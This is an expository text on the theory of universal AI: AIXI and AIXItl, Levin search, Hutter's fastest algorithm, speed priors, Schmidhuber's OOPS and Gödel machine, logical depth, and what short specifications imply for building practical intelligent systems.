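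Many good policies would not qualify. A chess program tuned on millions of games might beat every opponent and still have no short proof that it will earn any particular reward. Some policies never overestimate their reward, but the chosen formal system contains no proof of this. A policy can also qualify but go unused because its reward estimates are too low. For example, a policy that always estimates its reward as 0 can easily be proven never to overestimate, but AIXItl will ignore it whenever another qualifying policy gives a higher estimate.

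Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, any policy finds good actions without some process of justifying them. But he accepts that it might not be possible to turn this justification into an estimate of expected reward in a reasonable time. This seems a serious gap, because people and programs often choose well for reasons that nobody could turn into a proof.

Another weakness is that the theorem compares claims, not rewards. Suppose a policy that could earn 10 claims 10 in the first cycle but 0 in the second. Both claims are valid because neither is too high. If another policy claims 1 in the second cycle, AIXItl will switch to it and may earn only 1, although the first policy would have earned 10 on its own. Hutter raises a related problem, that a policy may be bad at continuing what another one started, as when a chess player takes over someone else's game. He expects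 less trouble when the task consists of separate episodes, because the switch can then happen between episodes.

### Approaching AIXI in the limit

Larger limits allow better policies, and Hutter expected AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as the limits grow. He also wrote that there is an algorithm whose outputs would eventually settle on AIXI's exact action, although nobody could tell when they had. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, found that no such algorithm exists in general.

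A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce answers that converge to the correct one, even if the program never indicates that it has got there. For example, a program can determine whether another program halts by outputting "no" while the other program runs and switching to "yes" if it halts. The answer changes at most once, so it is eventually right, but a user who sees "no" can't know whether that is final. Some questions are not even limit computable, such as whether a program will keep producing output forever.

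Leike and Hutter first show that AIXI is not computable for any reference machine. If it were, someone could write an environment that runs a copy of AIXI and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as the copy does, then a reward of 1 forever once the agent acts differently. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its usual actions. But a different action would have an expected reward of at least the environment's weight, which is fixed and positive because the environment has a finite program. AIXI would then have to deviate from its own choice, which is impossible. This is the agent version of the opposite-bit sequence argument.

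Ties are one of two further difficulties in approximating AIXI, because it is harder to establish that two values are exactly equal than to find the larger of two different values. With four cycles left in the button example, both plans are worth exactly 2, and the estimates of their values could keep changing order for ever as they approach 2.

The other difficulty arises when the agent has no fixed lifetime. Theorists usually handle this by discounting, which gives later rewards less and less weight so that the total stays finite. The older infinite-horizon definition of AIXI counts rewards only if the environment continues forever, but some environment programs stop producing percepts. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues without further reward. An agent that follows this definition chooses the second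 action. It also has to work out which programs will never stop producing percepts, and Leike and Hutter proved that, for some reference machines, this means AIXI is not limit computable.

With two changes, Leike and Hutter obtain a nearly optimal version of AIXI that is limit computable and has an infinite horizon. The agent accepts any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, so exact ties no longer matter, and it counts every reward it receives, whether or not the environment later ends. This version is still not computable in general. On one reference machine they constructed, any agent with a finite lifetime that always comes within a ninth of the best value would have to solve the halting problem.

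These difficulties come from not knowing the environment. If the agent knows its environment, a nearly optimal policy is computable, provided that the environment is computable and never stops and that the discounting is computable. The agent needs to search only as far as the point beyond which discounting makes all rewards negligible.

Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical research. Their nearly optimal agent meets that standard, but the standard is weak because it places no limit on how long the answers take to become good. Hutter had already described the convergence as extremely slow.

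### Bad reference machines

The weights AIXI gives to possible environments depend on the reference machine. For Solomonoff's predictor, changing the machine alters the bound on total error by at most a constant, because the predictor sees every bit regardless of what it guessed. But an agent that avoids an action may never learn that its beliefs about that action were wrong.

Adding a third program to the button example illustrates this. Suppose the program is very short on some reference machine and describes an environment where the left button still pays 0.5, but pressing the right button makes every reward from then on 0. If this program has a probability of 0.9, pressing right earns at most 0.1 per cycle on average, compared with 0.5 for pressing left, so AIXI will never press right, however many cycles remain. All three programs predict the same result from pressing left, so doing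 so provides no evidence against the third program, and its probability stays at 0.9.

Leike and Hutter proved a general version. For any computable policy and any threshold above zero, some reference machine makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the policy's expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays above the threshold. They call the resulting weights a dogmatic prior. In a prediction task that pays 1 for each correct bit, such a prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids the problem in this task, because the threat of losing later rewards doesn't affect it.

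They also constructed a machine on which all policies are equally good for an agent with a lifetime of m cycles. With two possible actions, every program on this machine begins with m extra bits, one for each cycle, and a 1 swaps the two actions in that cycle. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so both actions always have the same expected result.

AIXI is guaranteed to rank first in Hutter's ranking only if the agent and the ranking use the same machine. An AIXI built on one machine can get almost the lowest possible score when the ranking uses another machine's weights. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

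One reply is to require a natural reference machine. The machine that swaps actions looks artificial because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. Dogmatic machines are harder to exclude. With a threshold of one in a thousand, a program for the ordinary machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one, and the interpreter in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple. A dogmatic machine could therefore qualify as natural even under a rule requiring short interpreters in both directions. Such a rule would also need an agreed machine to compare others with. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

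The theorem does not show that ordinary machines produce dogmatic priors. On an ordinary machine, a program that punishes pressing right has a counterpart of similar length that punishes pressing left, and their effects might largely cancel out. This is a reason to expect AIXI to behave better in practice, but nobody has proved that it will.

Another reply is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and its average shortfall from the best achievable reward goes to zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. However, BayesExp must sometimes take actions even when there is good reason to expect that they will lose a lot of reward or be dangerous. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. An agent in an inescapable trap can therefore satisfy it easily, because its actions there make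 little difference to its reward.

Traps are common in practice. Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs flat, and then cannot learn from the experience. He concludes that an autonomous robot cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in ability to survive. This is a considerable concession, because the agent in his theory starts with no knowledge except a preference for short programs.

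Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, call universal AI of this kind "theoretically well understood". That is a fair description of its definition and computability, but a less convincing one of its optimality, since Leike and Hutter found that every known optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the reference machine.

### Agents that belong to the world they predict

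AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so no environment it considers can contain another AIXI. Its guarantees about prediction therefore do not cover a world with two AIXIs. Hutter's setting also gives the agent and the environment separate memories, and neither can read the other's, so AIXI's own program is never part of the world it predicts.

AIXItl has a milder form of the same problem. It is computable, so an environment containing a copy of AIXItl does belong to the class. But the copy takes about t × 2ˡ steps to choose each action, and the policies that AIXItl runs have only t steps to predict it. They could not simulate the copy, so they would have to find a shortcut.

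*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of what they predict. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that includes both the agent and its surroundings, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Its own behaviour can then be evidence about other agents. The Solomonoff prior supports this inference because a universe whose agents resemble one another has a shorter description than one whose agents all differ.

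The change affects how the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent that treats its own choice as independent of the other player's will defect, even against its copy. The agent that Meulemans and colleagues describe expects its copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. Decision theorists have long disputed whether this is rational. The framework follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world.

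These results on behaviour require only that the agent's hypotheses include the true universe. That condition is hard to satisfy when the hypotheses cover all computable universes. The agent can't predict its copy by simulating it, because it would have to simulate the copy simulating the agent, and so on without end. Meulemans and colleagues instead use a reflective oracle, the same kind of device that allows a Solomonoff predictor to belong to its own class.

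The extension requires this oracle, which no computer can implement, so the universal version of the embedded agent, like AIXI, is a definition rather than an algorithm. An agent with a narrower set of hypotheses can still predict its own actions with an ordinary amount of computation, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that AI agents built on large pretrained models already predict both actions and percepts. However, the guarantees apply to such an agent only if one of its hypotheses correctly describes a universe that contains the agent.

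## Universal search and priors that charge for running time

AIXItl gives every policy the same time limit, which the designer has to choose in advance. Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, needs no such limit. It runs all programs at once, gives shorter programs a larger share of the time, and stops when one of them outputs an answer that passes a check.

Programmers use a small version of the same idea. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a choice between depth-first and breadth-first search of a tree of possibilities, where the wrong choice can make a program 10,000 times slower. Alternating between the two takes at most about twice as long as the better method alone. Levin search extends this from two methods to every possible program.

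### How Levin search works

The method applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a number or filling in a Sudoku grid. The user supplies a program that checks answers, but doesn't need to know how to find them. The search then goes as follows:

1. Set the budget T to 1 step.
2. Run each program of l bits for up to T/2ˡ steps, including the time to check its output. Skip programs whose share is less than one step.
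3. If an output passes the check, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise, double T and go back to step 2.

No program may be the beginning of another. This rule keeps the shares from adding up to more than T.

Suppose some l-bit program finds a correct answer in t steps, checking included. It succeeds in the first round where T is at least 2ˡ × t, and since T doubles each time, T is then less than 2 × 2ˡ × t. All the earlier rounds together cost less than T, so the whole search takes fewer than 4 × 2ˡ × t steps. Running the programs in parallel, instead of restarting them each round, avoids the factor of 4. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the bound for this version:

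time of Levin search ≤ 2^length(p) × (running time of p + time to check its answer)

The bound holds for every program p that solves the problem, so the tightest limit on Levin search's running time comes from the solver with the best trade-off between length and speed.

For a 20-bit solver that needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10⁹ steps, or one second on an ordinary computer. For a 100-bit solver, the search takes about 10³⁰ times as long as the solver itself. Even if that solver needs only one step, the search would take 40,000 years at 10¹⁸ steps per second.

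The factor depends on the length of the solver, not the size of the problem. If a 100-bit program can complete Sudoku grids of any size n in n³ steps, Levin search takes at most 2¹⁰⁰ × n³ steps, plus 2¹⁰⁰ times the number of steps needed to check a grid. The search's running time grows at the same rate as the solver's, a property that Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, call almost too good to be true.

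One odd consequence concerns P and NP. If the two classes are equal, some program completes every solvable Sudoku in polynomial time, and so Levin search does too. Anyone can write this algorithm down today, without knowing whether P equals NP or what the fast program looks like. (On a Sudoku with no solution, the search would simply never stop.)

The exact schedule matters little in theory. Hutter discusses a cruder one, which gives every second step to program 1, every second remaining step to program 2, and so on down a numbered list. Levin search is itself one of the programs on the list, so the crude schedule is at most a constant factor slower than Levin search. For the same reason, Levin search is at most a constant factor slower than any cleverer search method. But that factor is 2 to the power of the cleverer method's length, which could easily be thousands of bits.

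### How large a constant the universe allows

Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, worked out a physical limit on such searches. In quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how many elementary operations it can perform per second. Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter in the observable universe over its whole age and got about 10¹²⁰ operations on about 10⁹⁰ bits.

The figure of 10¹²⁰ operations is an upper bound for a computer made of the whole universe. Since 10¹²⁰ is about 2³⁹⁹, Levin search on such a computer would have used all its operations to find a one-step solver of 399 bits, or about 50 characters of text. Lloyd also estimated, erring on the high side, that all the computers people had built by about 2001 had performed a total of 2 × 10³¹ operations, which is enough to find a one-step solver of about 104 bits.

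Growth in computing power extends the reach of Levin search slowly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. A decade at that rate multiplies it by 10¹⁰, which lets the search find solvers only 33 bits longer.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search gives the right program the same tiny share of time from beginning to end, because it can't recognise the program until an answer passes the check. Hutter's algorithm uses proofs to recognise good programs earlier. The user supplies a specification of the function to compute, and a slow program is specification enough. Three processes then run in parallel:

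- Process A gets 10% of the time and goes through all proofs in a fixed formal system. Whenever a proof shows that some program p computes the specified function within a time bound t_p(x) on every input x, A adds p and its bound to a list.
- Process B gets another 10% and works out what the bounds on the list come to for the current input. It divides its time as Levin search does, with larger shares for shorter programs and bounds.
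- Process C gets 80% and runs whichever program has the lowest bound so far. It allows 1 step, then starts again with 2 steps, then 4, and so on until a program finishes.

Hutter proved that the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p

for every program p with such a proof. The constants are

d_p = 40 × 2^(length(p) + length(t_p))

c_p = 40 × 2^(length(proof) + 1) × O(length(proof)²)

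where O(…) stands for some fixed multiple of the quantity in brackets.

The factor of 5 comes from process C. The limit on its final run may be as high as 2 × t_p(x) steps, and its earlier runs together can take as many steps again, for a total of up to 4 × t_p(x). Because C gets only 80% of the computing time, the whole algorithm may need 5 × t_p(x) steps to complete these runs. Giving C a larger share brings the factor close to 4. Schmidhuber reports that Hutter later found a way to bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

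The exponential overhead is now in d_p and c_p. The search for a proof does not use the input, so c_p is the same for every input, and a user who stores the results needs to run the search only once. The time needed to compute the time bound does depend on the input, but for many practical algorithms the bound is a simple formula that is much faster to evaluate than the algorithm is to run.

Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices, for which the standard method takes about 2n³ steps. Levin search does not help here because, as far as Hutter knew, checking a product is not much easier than computing it. But if a method exists that takes about n² log n steps and has the required proof, Hutter's algorithm is at most about 5 times slower than that method on large matrices, even if nobody has discovered the method.

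Even if the proof were only 100 bits long and the hidden multiple in c_p were 1, c_p would be about 10³⁶ steps, and the standard method would finish first on any matrix with fewer than about 800 billion rows. Real proofs about matrix algorithms are far longer than 100 bits, and each extra bit more than doubles c_p. Hutter admits that the constants are "tremendous" and hopes that theorem provers better than brute-force enumeration could reduce them.

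The guarantee is also limited in principle. Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest algorithm, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. Hutter's algorithm avoids this by excluding programs that lack a proof. For programs that have a correctness proof but no easily computed time bound, the multiplying factor becomes 5 + d_p, which is exponential again. The guarantee does not cover badly specified problems.

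If the specification is the shortest program that provably computes the function, Hutter's algorithm adds only a fixed number of bits to it, and the resulting program obeys the same time bound. Hutter drew the surprising conclusion that one program is both nearly the shortest and, apart from the constants, nearly the fastest. This analysis treats everything in a long, clever program as saving a fixed number of steps, but on inputs of practical size those steps can be almost the entire running time.

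### Kt: counting time in bits

Levin search treats one extra bit of program length like a doubling of running time, since either doubles the cost of the search. Levin's complexity measure Kt puts both on one scale:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ (time p takes to output x) }

Suppose a 100-bit program outputs x after 2⁶⁰ steps, and a 130-bit program outputs x after 2¹⁰ steps. The first program is better by the standard of Kolmogorov complexity, which counts only length. The second is better by the standard of Kt, with a score of 130 + 10 = 140 against 100 + 60 = 160, and Levin search would reach it about a million times sooner.

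Unlike K(x), Kt(x) is computable. A computer can run the rounds of Levin search in order, and once some program has output x, only finitely many others could still have a lower total of program length and log running time. A slow program cannot delay the result indefinitely, because its total increases with each extra step.

Kt penalizes running time fairly lightly because it adds only the logarithm of the time. Using all of Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations would add only 399 bits, which is negligible in a description of a gigabyte of data. Kt is a good measure of how hard it is to find a program by blind search, but much less useful for judging whether running the program afterwards would be feasible.

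### Speed priors

The Solomonoff prior gives a program the same weight whether it runs for a second or a trillion years. Schmidhuber (2002) proposed a computable alternative, the speed prior, which gives less weight to slow programs. He assumed that data which are very hard to compute are unlikely to occur.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, were the first to prove how well such priors predict in general and how long they take to compute. They also introduced a variant that divides each program's Solomonoff weight by its running time:

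S(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / (time p takes to output x), over all programs p that output x

In the Kt example, the two programs get weights of 2⁻¹⁶⁰ and 2⁻¹⁴⁰. Schmidhuber's original prior is similar, but it counts length twice, so a program's weight is 2^(−2 × length) divided by its running time, up to a constant factor.

The proof that these priors learn follows the one for Solomonoff's predictor. If a program of k bits outputs the data in t steps, S(x) is at least 2⁻ᵏ/t, so the total error is at most 0.69 × (k + log₂ t). For a 1,000-bit source, Solomonoff's bound was 693. If the source takes n² steps to output n bits, the bound for S is about 721 after a million bits and 749 after a trillion. More generally, the number of errors grows at most in proportion to log n on any sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time.

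Penalizing running time does little harm to prediction, even when the assumption behind the penalty is wrong. Filan and colleagues showed that S gives a total weight of at most 1/t to all the data that no program can output within t steps. This weight is tiny when t is large, but a source that needed Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ steps would add only about 277 to the bound on total error.

Computing the prior is the difficult part. The table gives the results for a sequence of n bits.

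| | Schmidhuber's speed prior | Variant by Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on sequences generated in polynomial time | at most proportional to log n | at most proportional to log n |
| Random sources with probabilities computable in polynomial time | no useful bound known | extra loss at most proportional to √(n log n) |
| Time to compute, any sequence | exponential in n | doubly exponential in n |
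| Time to compute, sequences generated in polynomial time | polynomial in n | exponential in n |

"Doubly exponential" means that the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in 2 to the power 2ⁿ. The extra loss for random sources is relative to a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Schmidhuber's prior has no known comparable guarantee because a record of coin flips needs a program about as long as itself, and penalizing that length twice lowers the weight too far for the proof to work. Filan and colleagues suspect that no such guarantee holds.

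These are upper limits on computing time, so faster methods might exist. But Filan and colleagues proved that no method can closely approximate either prior in polynomial time on all sequences. If one could, then a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what that method predicts could also be generated in polynomial time. The method would have to make few errors on this sequence, which is impossible because it gets every bit wrong.

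The polynomial time for Schmidhuber's prior on easy sequences is the most encouraging entry in the table, but the bound contains a factor of 2^(2k), where k is the length of the source's program. For a source of only 50 bits, this factor is about 10³⁰. As in Levin search, the time needed to find a program is still exponential in the program's length, but the bound counts as polynomial because k doesn't grow with n.

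In 1989, Vladimir Vovk found a predictor that runs in polynomial time. It predicts every source whose program length and running time fall within limits the designer fixes in advance, but it has no guarantee for a source that exceeds the time limit even slightly. The speed priors adapt to sources with any polynomial running time, but they need much more computation.

### Training sequences

None of these methods learns from one problem to the next, so Levin search takes as long on its thousandth problem as it would have if that problem had come first. In the 1980s, Solomonoff saw that experience could reduce the factor 2ˡ, because a solver that reuses parts of earlier solutions has a shorter description.

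Suppose a problem needs a 40-bit solver, but earlier solutions supply parts that reduce the new code to 25 bits. The search becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times faster. If the solver takes 1,000 steps, the search would take about 34 seconds instead of 13 days on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

Solomonoff wanted to teach machines with training sequences, in which each problem is only a little harder than the ones before. He used the term "conceptual jump size" for the amount of search needed to get from the known solutions to the next one. Splitting a 45-bit jump into jumps of 20 and 25 bits reduces the search from about 35 trillion program trials to about 35 million.

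A program that reuses an earlier solution has to specify which one, and choosing one of 1,000 stored solutions takes about 10 bits. Reusing a solution that saves fewer bits than this makes the program longer. As the library grows, each reference takes more bits, unless the search also learns which solutions are likely to be useful.

Solomonoff later proposed a "scientist's assistant" that would adjust the probabilities in Levin search based on past successes. Achille and Soatto relate the possible speed-up to the information that past data share with the solution. They describe this kind of learning as mostly an academic concern for decades. It requires a learned probability distribution over programs, which they think large language models have only recently made practical.

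### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

In the 1990s Schmidhuber and colleagues tried raising the probability of each successful program by a fixed learning rate. This solved some small problems that had defeated standard methods, but a change that suits one task can slow down the search on the next. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, limits that risk. It stores each successful program permanently and then divides its time on a new task in two:

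- Half goes to programs that begin with the most recent successful program and continue it. OOPS tests these only on the new task, because the stored part already solves the earlier ones.
- The other half goes to fresh programs, which may call or copy any stored code. OOPS tests these on all the tasks so far.

If the stored programs are useless, the new search still gets half the time, so it is slowed by only a small constant factor. Programs can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow them, so OOPS can find better ways to search.

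Schmidhuber tested OOPS on 60 tasks, using a personal computer and a language of 73 instructions. In the first 30 tasks, the program had to output n ones followed by n twos, with one task for each n from 1 to 30. The other 30 were Towers of Hanoi puzzles with up to 30 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 30 disks has more than a billion moves, but a short recursive program can generate it.

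When OOPS started directly on the Towers of Hanoi, it did not get beyond three disks within a week, which Schmidhuber considers a reasonable time. When it started with the simpler tasks, it solved all 60 tasks in about four days. The first three instructions of the Hanoi program raised the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier solution, including those for defining and calling functions, but the program did not call that solution itself. This reduced the Hanoi program from about 44 bits to 33, as measured by its probability. Schmidhuber estimates that the search became roughly 1,000 times faster and took days instead of years.

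This result shows that reuse can shrink the constant, but only for one transfer between two sets of tasks that Schmidhuber chose. He also raised the probabilities of several useful instructions by hand and represented the pegs in a convenient way. The choice of language can matter as much as the learning, since he calculated that OOPS could have solved the ten-disk puzzle within an hour, without any training tasks, if the language had contained only the seven instructions the solver needed.

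OOPS also needs someone to supply a good training sequence, since it does not invent easier tasks for itself, and a badly chosen sequence can take longer to solve than the final task alone. It does not suit an agent in an irreversible world because it has to undo the effects of each failed program, which is possible in a simulation but often not with a physical robot.

### The Gödel machine

An agent with a single lifetime cannot test a policy by living through it and then starting again. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes replacing such tests with proofs. A Gödel machine runs a solver, which interacts with the environment, alongside a proof searcher, which looks for improvements to the machine's own code.

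The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, the available information about the environment, and a utility function that defines its goal and can penalize computing time. The proof searcher uses a form of Levin search to find programs that write proofs. It looks for a proof that making a particular change now gives higher expected utility than keeping the current code and searching further. When it finds one, the machine makes the change, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

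For example, the machine could begin with AIXItl as its solver. AIXItl receives no reward until its long setup ends. If the axioms imply that pressing a certain lever always yields reward, a short proof may show that the machine should abandon the setup and start pressing the lever. AIXItl cannot make this change itself because its procedure is fixed.

Schmidhuber proved that every change the machine makes is "globally optimal", provided its axioms are consistent. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better change later, so a proof that changing now is better takes all later changes into account. The theorem only compares changing now with waiting, according to the machine's own axioms, and does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a useful change. The initial proof searcher has the usual exponential constant, which the machine can remove only after proving that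 a faster searcher is worthwhile. Schmidhuber left open which theorems a designer should add to the axioms to make the first proofs easy to find.

The machine may be unable to find proofs for many useful changes, as with AIXItl's policies. Schmidhuber replies that people are in no better position when no proof exists. But people often improve programs by trying a change and measuring the result, and a Gödel machine can act on such evidence only if it can prove from its axioms that the change is worthwhile.

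In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, described progress on implementing the Gödel machine. He had built a foundation for it called Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and modify itself, with about 50 million opportunities per second to do so on a desktop computer. The Gödel machine itself was still "ongoing work". It needed a formal description of its own operation, which was difficult because theorem provers normally reason about something that stays fixed, while this one would reason about running code that included the prover itself.

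Steunebrink also mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible theoretical obstacle, because it limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. He was not optimistic that anyone could program an "ultimate algorithm", start it and simply wait. He expected that people would have to teach, test and correct such systems as they grew, and was working on a separate project along those lines.

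## What a short description implies for practical systems

The equation for AIXI fits on one line, and a programmer could write Levin search in a few pages. Some people conclude from this that intelligence is simple and that AI lacks only computing power. The conclusion runs together four claims:

1. A short text can specify intelligent behaviour.
2. Some short program would behave intelligently if it had enough time.
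3. Some short program would behave intelligently and run fast enough to use.
4. People can find such a program without an enormous search.

The theorems about AIXI and related models support the claim about specification and, within limits, the claim about unlimited time, but they do not imply the claims about speed and ease of discovery.

### What the theorems support

AIXI is a short specification, so its length is no reason to reject it, though people who doubt that a high average reward amounts to intelligence can still do so. Someone also has to choose the reference machine, the length of the agent's life, and which outcomes earn a reward, since the equation only determines how the agent pursues that reward.

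AIXItl shows how a short program can be enough when time is unlimited. Suppose some program of a billion bits acts as capably as a person and has the proof that AIXItl requires. AIXItl can match the performance claimed for that program once its limits are large enough, and writing down a limit of a billion takes only 30 bits. But AIXItl may have to try 2^1,000,000,000 programs, so it could take far longer to run than the program it matches.

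Some tasks need a long program even when time is unlimited. Legg proved that for every n there is a sequence, with a complexity of about n bits, that only predictors of about n bits or more can learn. Such a predictor needs information that it could not get by observing the sequence. These sequences take extremely long to compute and may never matter in practice, but they rule out the strongest version of the claim, that one short program can learn everything computable.

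### Why speed and easy discovery do not follow

In 1965 Richard Stearns and Juris Hartmanis proved that a Turing machine can solve more problems when it has more time. Some problems therefore have a short, slow solution and no fast one of any length. Chess on an n × n board is an example, if games may last exponentially many moves. A short program can play it perfectly on a board of any size by exhaustive search, but in 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that any program that plays perfectly needs exponential time, whether or not P equals NP.

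A fast program for general intelligence may still be possible. Fraenkel pointed out that a moderately large game of Nim has even more possible moves than chess, yet Nim has an easy winning strategy, so the number of moves alone doesn't explain why chess is difficult, though it is often blamed. The result for large boards also concerns only perfect play in the worst positions. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computation than worst-case bounds imply.

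Even if a short, fast program exists, finding it may be infeasible. For example, a program containing a standard cipher and a 128-bit key can print a gigabyte of random-looking bits in about a second. Someone who has the gigabyte but not the key may have to try up to 2¹²⁸ keys, unless the cipher has a weakness. Trying them all at 10¹⁸ keys per second would take about 10 trillion years. Charles Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, calls an object "cryptic" if it has a short description that is hard to compute from the object itself.

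The difficulty extends beyond ciphers, which are designed to be hard to break. Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) proves that learning efficient programs from data is NP-hard. A fast method that always worked would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, including many for which none is known. This result is about the hardest data sets, and the data people care about could be easier. For typical data, Hirahara and Nanashima's *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* proves that NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard on average to estimate how long a program must be to fit noisy data about as well as possible. Whether NP is hard on average is an open problem.

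### Logical depth

Charles Bennett's logical depth supplies what Kolmogorov complexity leaves out, which is the running time needed to produce an object from a nearly shortest description. *Measuring complexity* (2019) gives a definition equivalent to

depth(x) = min { running time of p : U(p) = x and length(p) ≤ K(x) + s }

The significance level s is the number of bits by which a program may be longer than the shortest one. Suppose the shortest program for x takes 10¹² steps, but another program is five bits longer and takes only 1,000. Calling x deep would be misleading when a program only five bits longer produces it so quickly, and with s = 10 its depth is at most 1,000.

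Charles Bennett treats each program that outputs an object as a possible explanation of how the object arose. Any bits beyond the length of the shortest such program are ad hoc assumptions, and an object is deep if explaining it by a quick process requires many of them.

Two 18.4-terabyte files illustrate how much the length of a program can differ from the work needed to run it. The first file is a record of coin flips. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the file can produce it, but a program that contains the bits can print them at about one step per bit.

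The second file is a table of perfect play for every chess position with seven pieces, counting the kings. According to revoof's post on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, there are 423,836,835,667,331 such positions, and the table uses about 0.35 bits for each. The program that generates it works backwards from checkmates, much as Shannon's procedure does. Bojun Guo ran the program for five months on two machines, one of which had 384 processor threads. If 384 threads each performed a billion steps per second for all five months, the total would be about 5 × 10¹⁸ steps.

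| | Coin flips | Seven-piece chess table |
|---|---|---|
| Size of file | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ bits | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ bits |
| Shortest known program | about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ bits | roughly 10⁵ bits |
| Steps that program takes | about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | about 5 × 10¹⁸ |

A program could also print the chess table directly, but it would be more than 10¹⁴ bits longer than the generator, so it does not count unless s is enormous. As far as anyone knows, the chess table is deep. But someone might discover a short rule that immediately gives the right result for each position, as the binary rule does for Nim, which would show that the table is shallow. Charles Bennett admits that proving an object deep takes exponential effort, and that no one can prove an object shallow.

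Adding an eighth piece to a chess endgame table barely changes the program that generates it, but raises the number of positions about 90-fold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁶. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial table that covers 1.3% of those positions and takes up 63 tebibytes, and the full table is "not on the horizon".

The code for AIXItl is not deep in this sense. Charles Bennett calls an object "ambitious" if running it starts a long computation but the object contains no evidence that the computation has been done. The chess generator is ambitious. A user who needs a move in the next minute needs the finished table, which is deep, because the generator would take too long to run.

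Charles Bennett also proved a "slow growth law". A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. But a fast process can copy an object that is already deep, as when a single bacterium fills a flask of sterile nutrient with bacteria. So if a useful intelligent system has to be deep, its builders must either perform a long computation or start with something deep. Nobody has proved that such a system has to be deep, however. A human brain may be deep because of its long evolutionary history, while some other design with the same abilities could be much shallower.

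### The genome and the training program

The theorems leave open whether a short, fast program for intelligence exists, but the human genome offers some evidence. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so takes two bits to store, which means the genome would fit in about 775 megabytes.

The human genome is far too short to list the brain's connections. A human brain has very roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, and naming the neuron at the end of each connection takes about 37 bits. The full list would be some 600,000 times as long as the genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. The genome has to encode rules for growing a brain instead, and Zador argues that evolution has built into those rules much of what animals can do with little or no learning.

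Since brains work in real time, the genome is better evidence that a fairly short and fast program for general intelligence exists than any theorem about AIXI. Much of the genome has no known function, so the part that matters may be much shorter than 775 megabytes. But even one megabyte is eight million bits, and Levin search would be hopeless for programs far shorter than that.

The 775-megabyte figure also leaves out the living cell that a genome needs to function and the years of experience from which a child learns. Running the genome on a computer would require a substitute for the cell's chemistry. *Measuring complexity* contrasts two programs that describe a physical structure. One lists the density of its electrons and nuclei point by point, so it is very long but very fast. The other calculates the structure from quantum mechanics, so it is much shorter but slow. A program that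 grew a brain from the laws of physics could likewise be short but far too slow to use.

The core of a program that trains a language model can fit in a few hundred lines. Genewein and colleagues say that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a model's architecture and training algorithm, not with the trained model. On that comparison, practical AI looks almost as concise as AIXI.

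However, the training program produces nothing useful without its data. Genewein and colleagues mention text collections of three trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and models with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training such a model on that much text would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations if every parameter were used for every token. A complete description of the trained model must include the text, or at least a compressed version of it, which takes up terabytes.

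The training text is also the product of a very long history. By the slow growth law, a logically deep model could get much of its depth from what people have written, as a flask of bacteria gets its depth from the first bacterium. We therefore can't infer much from the short training code about how simple it would be to build intelligence from nothing.

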